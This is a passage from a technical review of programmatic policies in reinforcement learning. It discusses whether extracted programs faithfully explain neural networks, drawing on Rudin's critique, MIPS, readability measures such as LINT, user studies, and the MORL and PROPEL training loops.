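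| | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of steering, network | 0.5981 | 0.9008 |
| Standard deviation of steering, program | 0.1312 | 0.2483 |
| Distance before crashing with faulty sensors, network | 21 m | 71 m |
| Distance before crashing with faulty sensors, program | 1,976 m | 1,477 m |

Steering in TORCS runs from −1 to 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1. The network's 0.90 on Aalborg is close to what a driver would produce by switching between full left and full right, while the program steers much more gently.

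Each standard deviation comes from the car's own race, so the two figures show only that the policies disagree somewhere, since policies that agreed at every step would drive the same race. The network may swerve because it keeps getting into positions that need correcting, and it might steer gently if someone placed it on the program's line. If both figures came from the same states, the difference between them would be a lower bound on the root-mean-square difference between the policies' steering. On CG-Speedway-1 that bound would be 0.5981 − 0.1312 ≈ 0.47, almost a quarter of the steering range. The search already asks the network what it would do at each point of the program's lap, so measuring the agreement properly would have taken almost no extra computation.

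The sensor test is better evidence that the program and the network work differently. If the program described how the network uses engine speed and track position, the same fault should affect both in roughly the same way. Instead, the program drives about 90 times as far as the network on one track and about 20 times as far on the other.

The difference is unsurprising, because the search selects programs partly by return and the sketch allows only PID controllers. Verma and colleagues contrast their method with imitation learning, where the goal is to match the expert.

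Smooth steering is an advantage if the program is meant to replace the network, although this program was slower on both training tracks. It is a defect if the program is meant to explain the network. The steering program has a single PID controller that aims for the centre line and doesn't jerk the wheel, so it can't show why the network does. In general, where a program behaves better than its network, it fails to describe what the network does.

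The jerks may be noise around a sensible strategy that the program has captured. One could test this by artificially smoothing the network's steering and checking whether it still laps CG-Speedway-1 in 54 seconds. If it does, the jerks were incidental, but if it crashes, they were part of how it drives.

A similar problem arises in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. On Ms Pac-Man, its decision tree outperformed the network it came from, which was one reason the tree was used in a study with human participants. The participants had to work out which action the tree would choose, so their correct answers show that people can follow the tree, but not that they understand the network.

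Optimising for return doesn't always reduce fidelity. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits trees to maximise reward instead of classification accuracy, and reports better performance and greater consistency with the original policy. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) focuses imitation on the decisions that most affect return, much as VIPER does. According to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), most distillation methods still minimise only the difference in behaviour.

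### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use one model to explain another. She writes about prediction in courts and hospitals, but her argument also applies to policies.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the original. If the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains.

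Rudin also argues that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and, finding that this model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

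The cart-pole rule that Verma and colleagues found ignores the pole's angle, but the network may still use it. The angle results from past angular velocity and past pushes, so the other readings carry a good deal of information about it, and a rule can get many pushes right without using the angle.

Some of Rudin's objections have partial answers when the model is a policy. A user can run the program and the network side by side and see when they disagree. *Understanding Your Agent* gives an explanation only when the tree and the original policy choose the same action. This filters out plainly wrong explanations, but it leaves up to 17 per cent of decisions unexplained, and those may be the unusual ones that people most want explained. It also doesn't show that the tree and the policy reach that action in the same way.

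One can test whether the program and the network have the same reasons for their outputs by changing a single input, holding the others fixed, and comparing how the outputs change. But the altered state may be impossible, and the network's output for an impossible state means little. *ReShap* avoids this with a form of Shapley value, which measures how much the policy's expected output changes, on average, when one learns the value of an input. It computes the expectation over states that the policy visits. However, as in the COMPAS problem, an input can then get credit only because it correlates with another input that the network uses.

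Rudin recommends building an interpretable model from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, and argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict when the data have meaningful features. The racing car's sensors have meaningful names, yet the programs were slower than the networks on the training tracks. A better search might close that gap, but the search found no program for the Aalborg track without a network's guidance.

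This is less of a problem for Rudin than it seems, because she accepts black boxes as tools for finding out what is possible. Her argument supports extracting a program and running it in place of the network, but counts against continuing to use the network and showing people the program as an explanation.

A program that doesn't perform well enough to replace the network can still provide predictions about it to check. The drone study derives safety estimates from its trees, then simulates the original networks, and finds that the estimates differ from the simulation results by less than 0.6 percentage points. This result would be useful even if the trees and the networks reached their decisions in entirely different ways.

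### The perception gap

The programs discussed so far read named quantities, such as engine speed or angle. Verma and colleagues restricted their experiments to such inputs and left images to future work. A policy that receives camera images has no variable called "angle", so a separate perception system has to supply one before a short program can use it.

Let o be an image and h(o) the list of object positions that the perception system computes from it. The program's action is P(h(o)) and the network's is N(o). If the two actions agree, that is evidence about P and h together, but it doesn't show that the network represents object positions. If h misses an object, the action can be wrong even when every line of P is correct, and nobody will find the cause by reading P. A fidelity test in a simulator can miss this problem too, because the simulator can give the program exact positions that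 no camera system would deliver.

In *ReShap*, an image-processing network compresses four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, into 16 features, which the trees then test. The trees look simple, but a test such as "is feature 7 above 0.3?" means little until someone finds out what feature 7 responds to. The paper uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the extracted policies in ordinary sentences. This makes the policies easier to read, but the descriptions are not evidence of what the features detect.

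In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) record each neuron's response in a small policy network, along with the true state of the simulated world, and fit a tree that predicts the response from the state. Each path through the tree is a list of readable conditions, such as "speed below 5 and less than a metre from the edge" (an invented example). The true state isn't available outside the simulator, so they also train a classifier that predicts the path from the neuron's response. They score the path by the fraction of its conditions that actually hold, so four out of five gives 0.8.

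This measures the perception gap directly, which comparing actions can't do. It requires a simulator that provides the true state, and it shows what each neuron's response correlates with but not how the network computes that response.

### Programs from inside the network

Other researchers try to recover the computation itself. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that carries information forward. If xᵢ is the current element, the network computes hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and outputs yᵢ = g(hᵢ). MIPS has four steps:

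1. **Train a small network.** An automatic search looks for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy.
2. **Simplify it.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. MIPS transforms the weights into a standard form with as many zeros and whole numbers as possible.
3. **Find the discrete states.** The hidden states tend to fall into tight clusters, which MIPS translates into bits or integers. For example, values near 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all lie on a scale with steps of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network then becomes a lookup table.
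4. **Find formulas.** A search looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and inserts them into a Python program.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. In plain words, the program runs:

```
for each pair of bits c and d, lowest place first:
    new a = b xor c xor d
    new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
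    output a
```

Here b is the carry, as in addition on paper. It corresponds to a visible grouping of the network's hidden states, which is evidence that the network itself keeps track of a carry. Imitation from outside could have found the same program without providing this evidence. Michaud and colleagues also proved, partly by hand, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not only those in the test set. The program completely describes what the network learned to do, so the network is no longer needed, as in the first half of Rudin's dilemma.

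MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from input-output examples alone, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent network had mastered, so the success rate applies only to networks that already worked perfectly. MIPS failed when noise blurred the clusters and when the network stored information in continuous values. The second failure is a serious limitation for control, where angles and speeds are continuous.

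In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) handle continuous values by changing the network. They designed a transformer in which attention can only copy a value from one position to another, and small separate units do the arithmetic, usually on two inputs each. During training, the network gradually moves from using weighted mixtures of values to selecting specific values to copy and combine. Afterwards, the researchers use statistical tests to identify what each attention unit copies, and search for a formula that describes each arithmetic unit.

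The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, against 21 for MIPS. They also reproduced five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillation, with small errors. The task set excludes tasks whose rules the formula search can't express. The researchers state that their design gives up some of a transformer's power and that their models are small. The design can't be applied to a network already trained in the ordinary way.

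In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the larger of the last two numbers. A normal version of the network computes this by arithmetic, adding any positive difference to the previous number. When the researchers removed the arithmetic units, the network learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. Both networks give the same answers, so a program fitted to those answers would be equally faithful to both but would misdescribe how at least one of them works.

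Networks in ordinary use are harder to explain with a program. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) work with individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 examples of a head's attention pattern, and it wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The program is again an imitation, but one can replace the head's pattern with the program's and check whether the model still works, which isn't possible when a program imitates a whole policy.

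Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by as little as 16 per cent. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 per cent when they replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads. Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting heads, which did more damage than replacing them in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced, so for those heads the test doesn't show that the programs captured anything.

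Another reason for caution is that the best program for a head was written for a different head 95.8 per cent of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of the time in TinyLlama. Many of the programs attend mainly to the first word, a general pattern that fits many heads while revealing little about any of them.

The most direct approach is to read the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives a network's weights as text and can't run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the experiments with Claude and also forbids running the network in most tests. Reading the weights avoids the question of which states to sample, because the weights determine what the network does in every state.

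MIPS, the redesigned transformer and the attention programs have so far dealt with text and lists of numbers. The drone trees and the racing programs come from control, and the evidence for those policies still consists almost entirely of comparing the program's behaviour with the network's, without examining the network's internals.

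## How readable are the programs, and what does readability cost?

Verma and colleagues presented their racing programs as interpretable without testing them on readers. They wrote that interpretability is a qualitative metric that "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and offered the accelerator program itself as evidence. According to Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, researchers in the field commonly print a few programs and claim that people can interpret them.

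Testing the claim requires a measurable definition of "readable". Most researchers start from simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Kohler and colleagues take two senses of simulatability from a 2018 article by Zachary Lipton. The first is how hard it is to reproduce the computation from a given state to an action, and the second is how hard it is to read the entire policy.

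A policy can do well in one sense and badly in the other. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted has 769 nodes, of which 384 are questions and 385 are possible answers. If the tree were perfectly balanced, each decision would take only eight or nine questions, but a reader would have to go through all 384 to know the whole policy. The small cart-pole network described earlier has only 114 numbers to read, but uses all of them in every decision. Lipton argued that a compact network can therefore be more interpretable than a very deep tree.

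Following a decision correctly doesn't always bring understanding. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for mountain car, the hill-climbing task. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

```
left  =  0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
right = −0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. The six multiplications are easy to check with a calculator, but they don't show why pushing right is a good idea. Subtracting the first line from the third shows that, at p = −0.5, "right" beats "left" whenever v is above about −0.009. Like the pendulum program, the policy therefore pushes with the swing: it pushes left if the car is already rolling left, and otherwise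 pushes right.

### A comparison of 40,000 policies

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer could make instead. They took trained networks from a public collection for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. For the Atari games, the policies received object positions instead of pixels. From these networks they distilled about 40,000 smaller policies, some 35,000 of them for classic control and only 400 for Atari. The policies belong to four classes:

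- linear rules, like the one for mountain car;
- decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees of the same sizes, whose questions can combine several readings;
- small neural networks.

They then unfolded every policy into plain Python and used two proxies for the effort of reading it: the time the program takes to choose an action, for following one decision, and its size in bytes, for reading the whole policy.

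Without the unfolding, policies of the same class got nearly the same scores whatever their size, because ordinary software libraries hide the differences. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the software affects such measurements. Its tree programs take 79 microseconds per action as Python code, while trees of the same size take 236 microseconds in a standard library.

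On classic control tasks, trees were more readable than networks by the time measure, but networks were sometimes more readable by the size measure than trees with a similar number of parameters.

No class of policy offered the best balance of reward and readability across all tasks. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, a small network gave the best trade-off, whichever measure was used. On Pong, a tree did. LunarLander policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise.

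The distilled policies almost always matched their networks on classic control, but on average they fell short on the larger tasks, the robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 dimensions, although some fairly simple policies solved Pong, with 20 dimensions, and HalfCheetah, with 17. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability scores of good policies from features of the task, the number of state dimensions was the most important feature, with 81 per cent of the total importance for the time measure and 36 per cent for the size measure.

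The failure on Seaquest applies to those 400 Atari policies, with at most 128 nodes per tree, and to a threshold of 2,000 points, so it doesn't rule out a short program that can play the game. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their oracles on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Seaquest was one of the eight. The method first removes inputs that never change, which cuts Seaquest's inputs from 172 to 54. But success there means matching the oracle's score, which may be well below 2,000.

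*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures more directly how much performance is lost by making a policy readable. The method trains a "soft" tree, in which every question gets a graded answer between yes and no, so all branches contribute to the action. After training, it converts each question into an ordinary yes-or-no test that a person can follow. On cart-pole, the conversion lowers the average return only from 500 to 499.5. On LunarLander, the return drops from 97.9 to −88, while a neural network scores 87.7. The soft tree was at least as good as the network, so the loss came from the conversion rather than the tree structure.

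### Do time and size measure understanding?

Time and size are reasonable measures of readability for policies of the same form. If one decision tree has twice as many tests as another on the same readings, both a person and a computer will take longer to read through it.

Size and running time are less convincing measures of readability when the programs take different forms. A processor can multiply by 30.830 almost as easily as it can compare two numbers, but most people find the multiplication harder. Variable names barely affect running time, and a helpful name such as `angular_velocity` takes up more bytes than `s[3]`, so labelling the variables makes a program "less readable" by the size measure. The pendulum formula discussed earlier, with its cosine of an exponential, is shorter than the equivalent if-statement, but the if-statement is the one an engineer would understand.

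Kohler and colleagues tested no people. They say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but the titles of the studies they cite refer to classification models and medical data mining, and one of them is a position paper. The check was also a lenient one. They wanted to reproduce the common finding that trees are easier than networks, as well as Lipton's point that networks can be easier than trees. With one measure favouring trees and the other sometimes favouring networks, they could count either result as a success. (They also found that the time needed to verify a small network rises steeply as it gets slower and larger, which relates the measures to another computation but not to a reader.)

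Someone who supervises a policy may have to follow it for a whole episode, so Kohler and colleagues also added up the running time over episodes. The trade-offs stayed the same, but the researchers warn that episode length can depend on the policy. In cart-pole, for example, a policy that drops the pole after nine steps would seem easy to follow because the episode ends so early.

### How long must an optimal program be?

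Experiments like these can't show whether a better search would have found a program that is both short and good. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) answers part of this question with a proof for one family of navigation tasks.

Their gridworld is a square map divided into convex polygons, called regions. Each region allows certain directions of travel, and each move is a straight line within one region. An optimal policy takes the agent from a fixed starting point to a target region in the fewest moves.

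It would be convenient if the policy could simply name one direction for each region. Shabadi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. The program therefore needs some way to keep track of how far the agent has got. Their language does this with a sequence of loops, each of which runs until the agent reaches a particular edge. Inside a loop, each instruction has roughly this form:

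```
from edge A: go to edge B, as close as possible to corner C
             if B is out of reach, go to edge D instead
```

In one example, the agent spirals through four regions towards a target in the middle. A list of moves would get longer with each turn of the spiral, but a single loop covers all the turns, and the whole program takes 11 lines.

The main theorem is that a map with n regions always has an optimal program of size at most O(n⁴), provided that the target can be reached. The count goes as follows. The map has at most n² edges. The algorithm that writes the program starts a new loop each time the path meets an edge for the first time, so there are at most n² loops. The m-th loop deals with only m edges and needs at most 12 instructions for each. The total is therefore at most

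12 × (1 + 2 + … + n²) = 6n²(n² + 1).

For the spiral map, with n = 5, the theorem's upper limit is 3,900 instructions, too many for a readable program, though the map actually needs only 11 lines. The theorem also assumes that each coordinate takes up a fixed amount of space, which Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The map must be known, two-dimensional and deterministic. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in general whether the target can be reached.

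Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could come close to the fewest moves. This question may matter more for readability than the theorem, since many people would accept a slightly longer route to get a much shorter program.

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin similarly showed in 2022 that a continuous maze always has a small oblique tree that solves it optimally. Kohler and colleagues mention this result but object that a policy isn't interpretable just because it is a tree. The same objection applies to a bound on program length.

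### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Bashir and colleagues propose a test that is closer to comprehension, the LLM-based interpretability score, or LINT. A language model receives a program and a description of its programming language, and explains in ordinary words what the program does. A second copy of the model receives the explanation and the language description, but not the program, and tries to write the program again. If the original can be understood, the new program should behave like it. For a set of n programs,

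LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave.

The explaining model could inflate the score by dictating the code line by line. It could even describe a neural network this way, weight by weight. The instructions therefore forbid line-by-line explanations and programming jargon, and a third copy of the model checks for jargon. The second model makes five attempts from each explanation, and only the best one counts, so the score is somewhat generous.

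Bashir and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the score, so they used obfuscated programs, which do the same thing as the originals but are harder to read. The first test had ten standard exercises in the language C, such as computing factorials. The obfuscated versions were winning entries from a contest for unreadable C programs. GPT-4 rebuilt every plain program correctly and none of the obfuscated ones, so the scores were 1.0 and 0.0.

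The second test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and attack. Twenty policies came from a synthesis algorithm and ten from human programmers. To obfuscate them, Bashir and colleagues added lines that don't affect how the policy plays. They added 10 lines to the synthesised policies for the lighter obfuscation and 23 for the heavier one, and 38 and 71 lines to the human-written policies.

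| Agreement between original and rebuilt program | No added lines | Lighter version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Synthesised, same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written, same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

As a baseline, a different synthesised policy picked at random from the same twenty agrees with the original on 0.733 of actions and 0.615 of match results. With 23 useless lines added, the explanation was no more helpful than picking another policy at random.

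The scores fall as the obfuscation increases, as Bashir and colleagues predicted. But they assume that useless lines make a policy harder for people to understand, and the result supports LINT only if that is true. Counting lines would have ranked the MicroRTS policies in the same order without a language model. The C programs are better evidence on this point, because in the pair that the paper prints, the obfuscated program is shorter. But the plain C programs are textbook exercises, so once an explanation reveals that a program computes factorials, the second model can write one from memory.

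An inaccurate explanation can also get a high score. According to one of the printed explanations, units that can't train a worker "remain idle", but the program makes them attack any enemy in range. The second model wrote the attack instruction anyway, perhaps because it had the description of the language. A person with only the explanation would have got this wrong.

Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may draw on more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program would have. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that few studies of model-written code involve people, and finds no proof yet that a language model can safely replace human evaluators.

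### What people can do with a readable policy

Several research groups have put policies in front of people, mostly to see whether they could predict an action.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* reports a study in which 15 participants each received three cart-pole policies (a tree, a list of rules and a neural network) and worked out what each policy would do in five states. They finished faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more interpretable and usable than the network. The network had been simplified to spare the participants, with its weights reduced to two values. When they saw the full version afterwards, they said they would have given up on it. The paper reports ratings and times, but not how many answers were correct.

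*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports how accurately participants worked out the acceleration and lane changes that a driving policy would choose. They were more accurate with a tree than with a neural network, and they checked both the tree and a written paragraph version of it faster than they checked the network.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a much larger study, the most useful one here because it tests a program as an explanation. The 231 online participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next action, four times without help and then four times with an explanation of the car's policy. Each participant saw one of four formats: a tree, an if-else program with the logic of such a tree, a written description,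 or a tidied-up version of that description.

The study measured how much the explanation improved people's predictions, weighted by their confidence, on a scale from −8 to 8. Compared with the tidied-up text, the tree raised this score by 2.5 points and the program by 1.4. Yet participants rated the tidied-up text as more useful than either, and found the program the hardest format to use. One called it "functionally useless". People with little computer science experience, however, predicted better with the tidied-up text than with the tree or the program.

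The same programmatic policy can be easier or harder for people to use depending on how its logic is presented, and their opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well they can use it.

The second lesson makes the user study in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* weaker evidence. In the study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of policy for Pong and gave the tree programs the highest ratings for interpretability, explainability and trust. But these ratings are opinions about the policies, and they come from people who know the field. The paper calls the study limited and recommends a more varied group of participants.

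Wang and colleagues, who described single neurons with readable conditions, ran what they call a minimal study. Participants read a logic program and chose between the policy's actual steering and steering in the opposite direction. They did better than chance, which shows that they learned something from the program about whether the policy would steer left or right.

The evidence on synthesised programs is therefore limited. The largest study used hand-written policies with at most four levels of questions, not programs extracted from a network. None of these studies asked participants to find a fault in a policy, although finding faults is one of the main reasons for wanting a readable one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* comes closest, because it identifies a fault in its own Pong program, which partly follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. But earlier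 work had already reported this flaw in Pong policies, so the researchers knew what to look for.

### Readable code in 2026

Recent papers often describe programs written with language models as interpretable. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) present a 59-line Python program for LunarLander that they say engineers can "directly" inspect and modify. The program earns a lower average reward than a neural policy (144 against 214) but succeeds in more episodes (70 per cent against 60 per cent). Their search scores each program on ten episodes, and if the success rates also come from ten, the difference is a single landing. They measure interpretability by the number of lines and by cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code), and they report no test on people.

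Their own example shows why such a test would be useful. The paper prints a simplified excerpt of the program, whose braking rules amount to this:

```
# Phase 1: high altitude
if height > 0.6:
    if falling faster than 1.0: fire main engine
# Phase 2: mid altitude
else if height > 0.2:
    if falling faster than 0.5: fire main engine
# Phase 3: low altitude
if falling faster than 0.2: fire main engine
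```

Suppose the lander is upright at a height of 1 and falling at a speed of 0.5. The first block chooses no action, so the program goes on to the last rule, which isn't restricted to low altitudes, and fires the engine. Anyone who relied on the comments in the excerpt would expect the engine to stay off, because the comments suggest that only the first rule applies. The full program may handle this case differently.

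*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) found a similar problem in its best program, which controls the rolling of metal. One branch, labelled "conservative", can never run because an earlier line already handles every case it covers. A reader who didn't notice would think the policy had a cautious mode. The paper argues that an expert can inspect each decision of such a program, but manual inspection doesn't scale to the dozens of candidates that one search produces, so it adds an automated audit.

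Krishnan and colleagues write that researchers have paid considerably less attention to how well players understand learned strategies than to the algorithms that learn them. They leave a test of their own strategies to future work.

*InterPReT* (2026) is an exception. In it, people without programming experience teach a simulated car to drive through demonstrations and spoken-style instructions. The system turns these into a policy with a code structure and shows the user a plain-language summary. One summary said that the car slows down when a reading called "border" indicates a sharp corner. The user then asked for full speed whenever "border" was below 0.4, and the system added that condition to the code. Some participants picked up variable names this way and used them to control the policy, although they had read only a description of the program.

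## Can a network be improved by repairing its program?

In 2018 Bhupatiraju and colleagues proposed MORL (mixed optimisation for reinforcement learning), which makes program edits like the *InterPReT* user's a regular step in training a network. MORL switches the policy between network and program forms because a training algorithm can improve a network through many small numerical adjustments but usually can't do the same for a program, while a person can usually correct a program by hand but can hardly correct a network.

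### The four steps of MORL

A round starts from a network πₜ, which may be untrained:

1. **Synthesise.** A search such as NDPS or VIPER extracts a program Pₜ that behaves much like πₜ.
2. **Repair.** A person edits the program, or a logical solver changes it until it meets a stated constraint. The result is P′ₜ.
3. **Imitate.** A new network π′ₜ learns to copy P′ₜ.
4. **Optimise.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves π′ₜ by gradient descent, which gives πₜ₊₁.

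In symbols, one round is πₜ → Pₜ → P′ₜ → π′ₜ → πₜ₊₁. The rounds continue until the policy performs well enough and meets its constraints. A user satisfied after step 3 can stop there.

Bhupatiraju and colleagues expect the alternation to help training escape local optima, which are policies that no small adjustment improves even though much better policies exist. Suppose a cart-pole policy always pushes the wrong way. Gradient descent has to correct this by changing many weights a little at a time, while a person can swap "left" and "right" in the program.

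However, the translations from network to program and back are only approximate. A constraint that holds for P′ₜ may therefore fail for π′ₜ, and even if it holds for π′ₜ, step 4 can break it.

### The cart-pole experiment

Bhupatiraju and colleagues tried the idea on the 200-step version of cart-pole. They trained a policy that performed badly and wrote it as a decision tree of the kind VIPER produces. They then changed some values in the tree by hand so that the cart moved in the direction the pole was leaning, and made further edits by hand to produce a third tree. They trained a network to copy each of the three trees by behaviour cloning, then improved each network with TRPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps.

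| Average return (maximum 200) | Worst | Intermediate | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 9.28 | 104.0 | 200.0 |
| Network trained to copy it | 10.64 | 66 | 185 |
| The same network after brief fine-tuning | 38.65 | 79.03 | 176.8 |

"Brief" means 25 rounds of training, each with ten practice runs of 200 steps.

The largest gains came from the edits. Changing a few values in the worst tree multiplied its return by eleven before any network had trained on it. Copying the intermediate tree into a network then reduced its return by more than a third. Fine-tuning raised the returns of the two weaker networks but lowered the best network's return from 185 to 176.8. The paper doesn't report how much these averages vary, so this drop may be noise.

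### Does repair speed up training tenfold?

Bhupatiraju and colleagues conclude that TRPO takes "an order of magnitude longer" to become near-optimal when it starts from the worst policy than when it starts from a repaired one. They base this on learning curves over 250 rounds, averaged over five runs.

The speed-up depends on what score counts as near-optimal. If the threshold is 180, the network copied from the best tree passes it before fine-tuning begins, so its training time is zero and the speed-up is infinite. If the threshold is 195, the usual standard for solving this task, that network still has to improve, and the speed-up could be almost anything.

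The repaired policy led because it started with a higher score, not because it learned faster. In the first 25 rounds, the worst network gained 28 points and the intermediate one gained 13, so the gap between them shrank from 55 to 40.

The comparison also had an unusually bad starting point. A cart that always pushes in the same direction drops the pole after nine or ten steps, and one that pushes at random lasts about twenty, so the worst tree, at 9.28, was worse than chance. People normally train cart-pole networks from random weights, but the fine-tuning experiment has no such run. TRPO may need much less time from random weights than from a network that has learned to do the wrong thing.

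The experiment also covers only part of the loop. Bhupatiraju and colleagues assume that existing methods can handle the synthesis step and do not carry it out separately. They made the second repair on the repaired tree, without first training a network and extracting a new program from it, so the experiment can't show whether a second round adds anything to the first.

### What came from the program and what came from people

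The researchers supplied the decisive knowledge that the cart should follow the pole. They could have written this rule down without extracting a program, and they could learn little from a network that kept the pole up for nine steps. Their best program already scored the maximum of 200, and every network trained from it was worse than the program.

The program did let people add their own knowledge. Nobody could easily express "follow the pole" by editing the 114 weights of a small network, but in a tree it takes a few changed values, and people can test the result immediately. Programs in general have this advantage, though, including a tree written from scratch.

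One could test what extraction contributes by giving some people the extracted tree and asking others to write a tree for the same task without it. If both groups produce equally good trees, extraction adds nothing to the repair. A second comparison could supply the same hint in another form, such as a small bonus reward for following the pole. Bhupatiraju and colleagues ask whether a program helps people find better repairs, but their experiment has no group that works without one.

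Cart-pole is also too easy to show where the loop would be most useful, which is on a task where a person can fix the program's worst mistakes but the program's language is too simple to express the best policy. The network could then add the fine control that the program lacks.

### PROPEL: a network that corrects a program

PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues published in 2019, is a more developed loop for such tasks. It has no manual repair step, and it returns a program at the end. The network learns only a correction to the current program, and PROPEL then searches for a new program that includes the correction.

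Let π be the current program, f a neural network, and J(π) the expected total cost of a policy, which training is meant to minimize. Each round has three steps.

**Lift.** Combine program and network into a mixed policy,

h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s),

where λ is a small number between 0 and 1.

**Update.** Hold the program fixed and improve the network by gradient descent,

f ← f − ηλ ∇J(π + λf),

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇J shows how the cost changes as the network changes. PROPEL repeats this step many times per round. The program itself needs no gradient, which matters because an if-statement usually doesn't have a useful one.

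**Project.** Search for the program closest to the mixed policy,

π_new = arg min ‖π′ − h‖², over all permitted programs π′.

The projection is an extraction like those described earlier, with h as the oracle and a DAgger loop to collect states. PROPEL also keeps the states from earlier rounds and relabels them with the new oracle, which saves practice runs.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program sets a car's accelerator to 0.40 in some state, the network outputs 0.5 and λ is 0.2. The mixed policy then sets the accelerator to 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the search looks for a program that outputs something near 0.50 in that state. If no permitted program can do this without getting worse in other states, part of the improvement is lost.

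### What the theorem guarantees

Verma and colleagues treat the loop as a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that take a gradient step in a large space and then return to the nearest point of a smaller one. Their main theorem compares the average cost of the programs from T rounds with the cost of π*, the best permitted program. With a suitable step size,

E[(1/T) Σ J(πₜ)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

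Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, β bounds their systematic error (bias), and ε bounds the error of each projection. If β is zero, ε is 0.04 and σ is 1, the bound is about 0.22 after 100 rounds, leaving out a constant factor. More rounds bring it closer to 0.2. Projection errors therefore don't accumulate from round to round, but they keep the bound from falling below 0.2.

The theorem concerns the average program, so the last one could be worse. It also does not bound how far the best permitted program is from the best network.

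The most doubtful assumption is that J is convex over policies, meaning that the cost of an average of two policies is never higher than the average of their costs. This assumption easily fails in driving. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, both do well, but a policy that averages their steering hits the obstacle.

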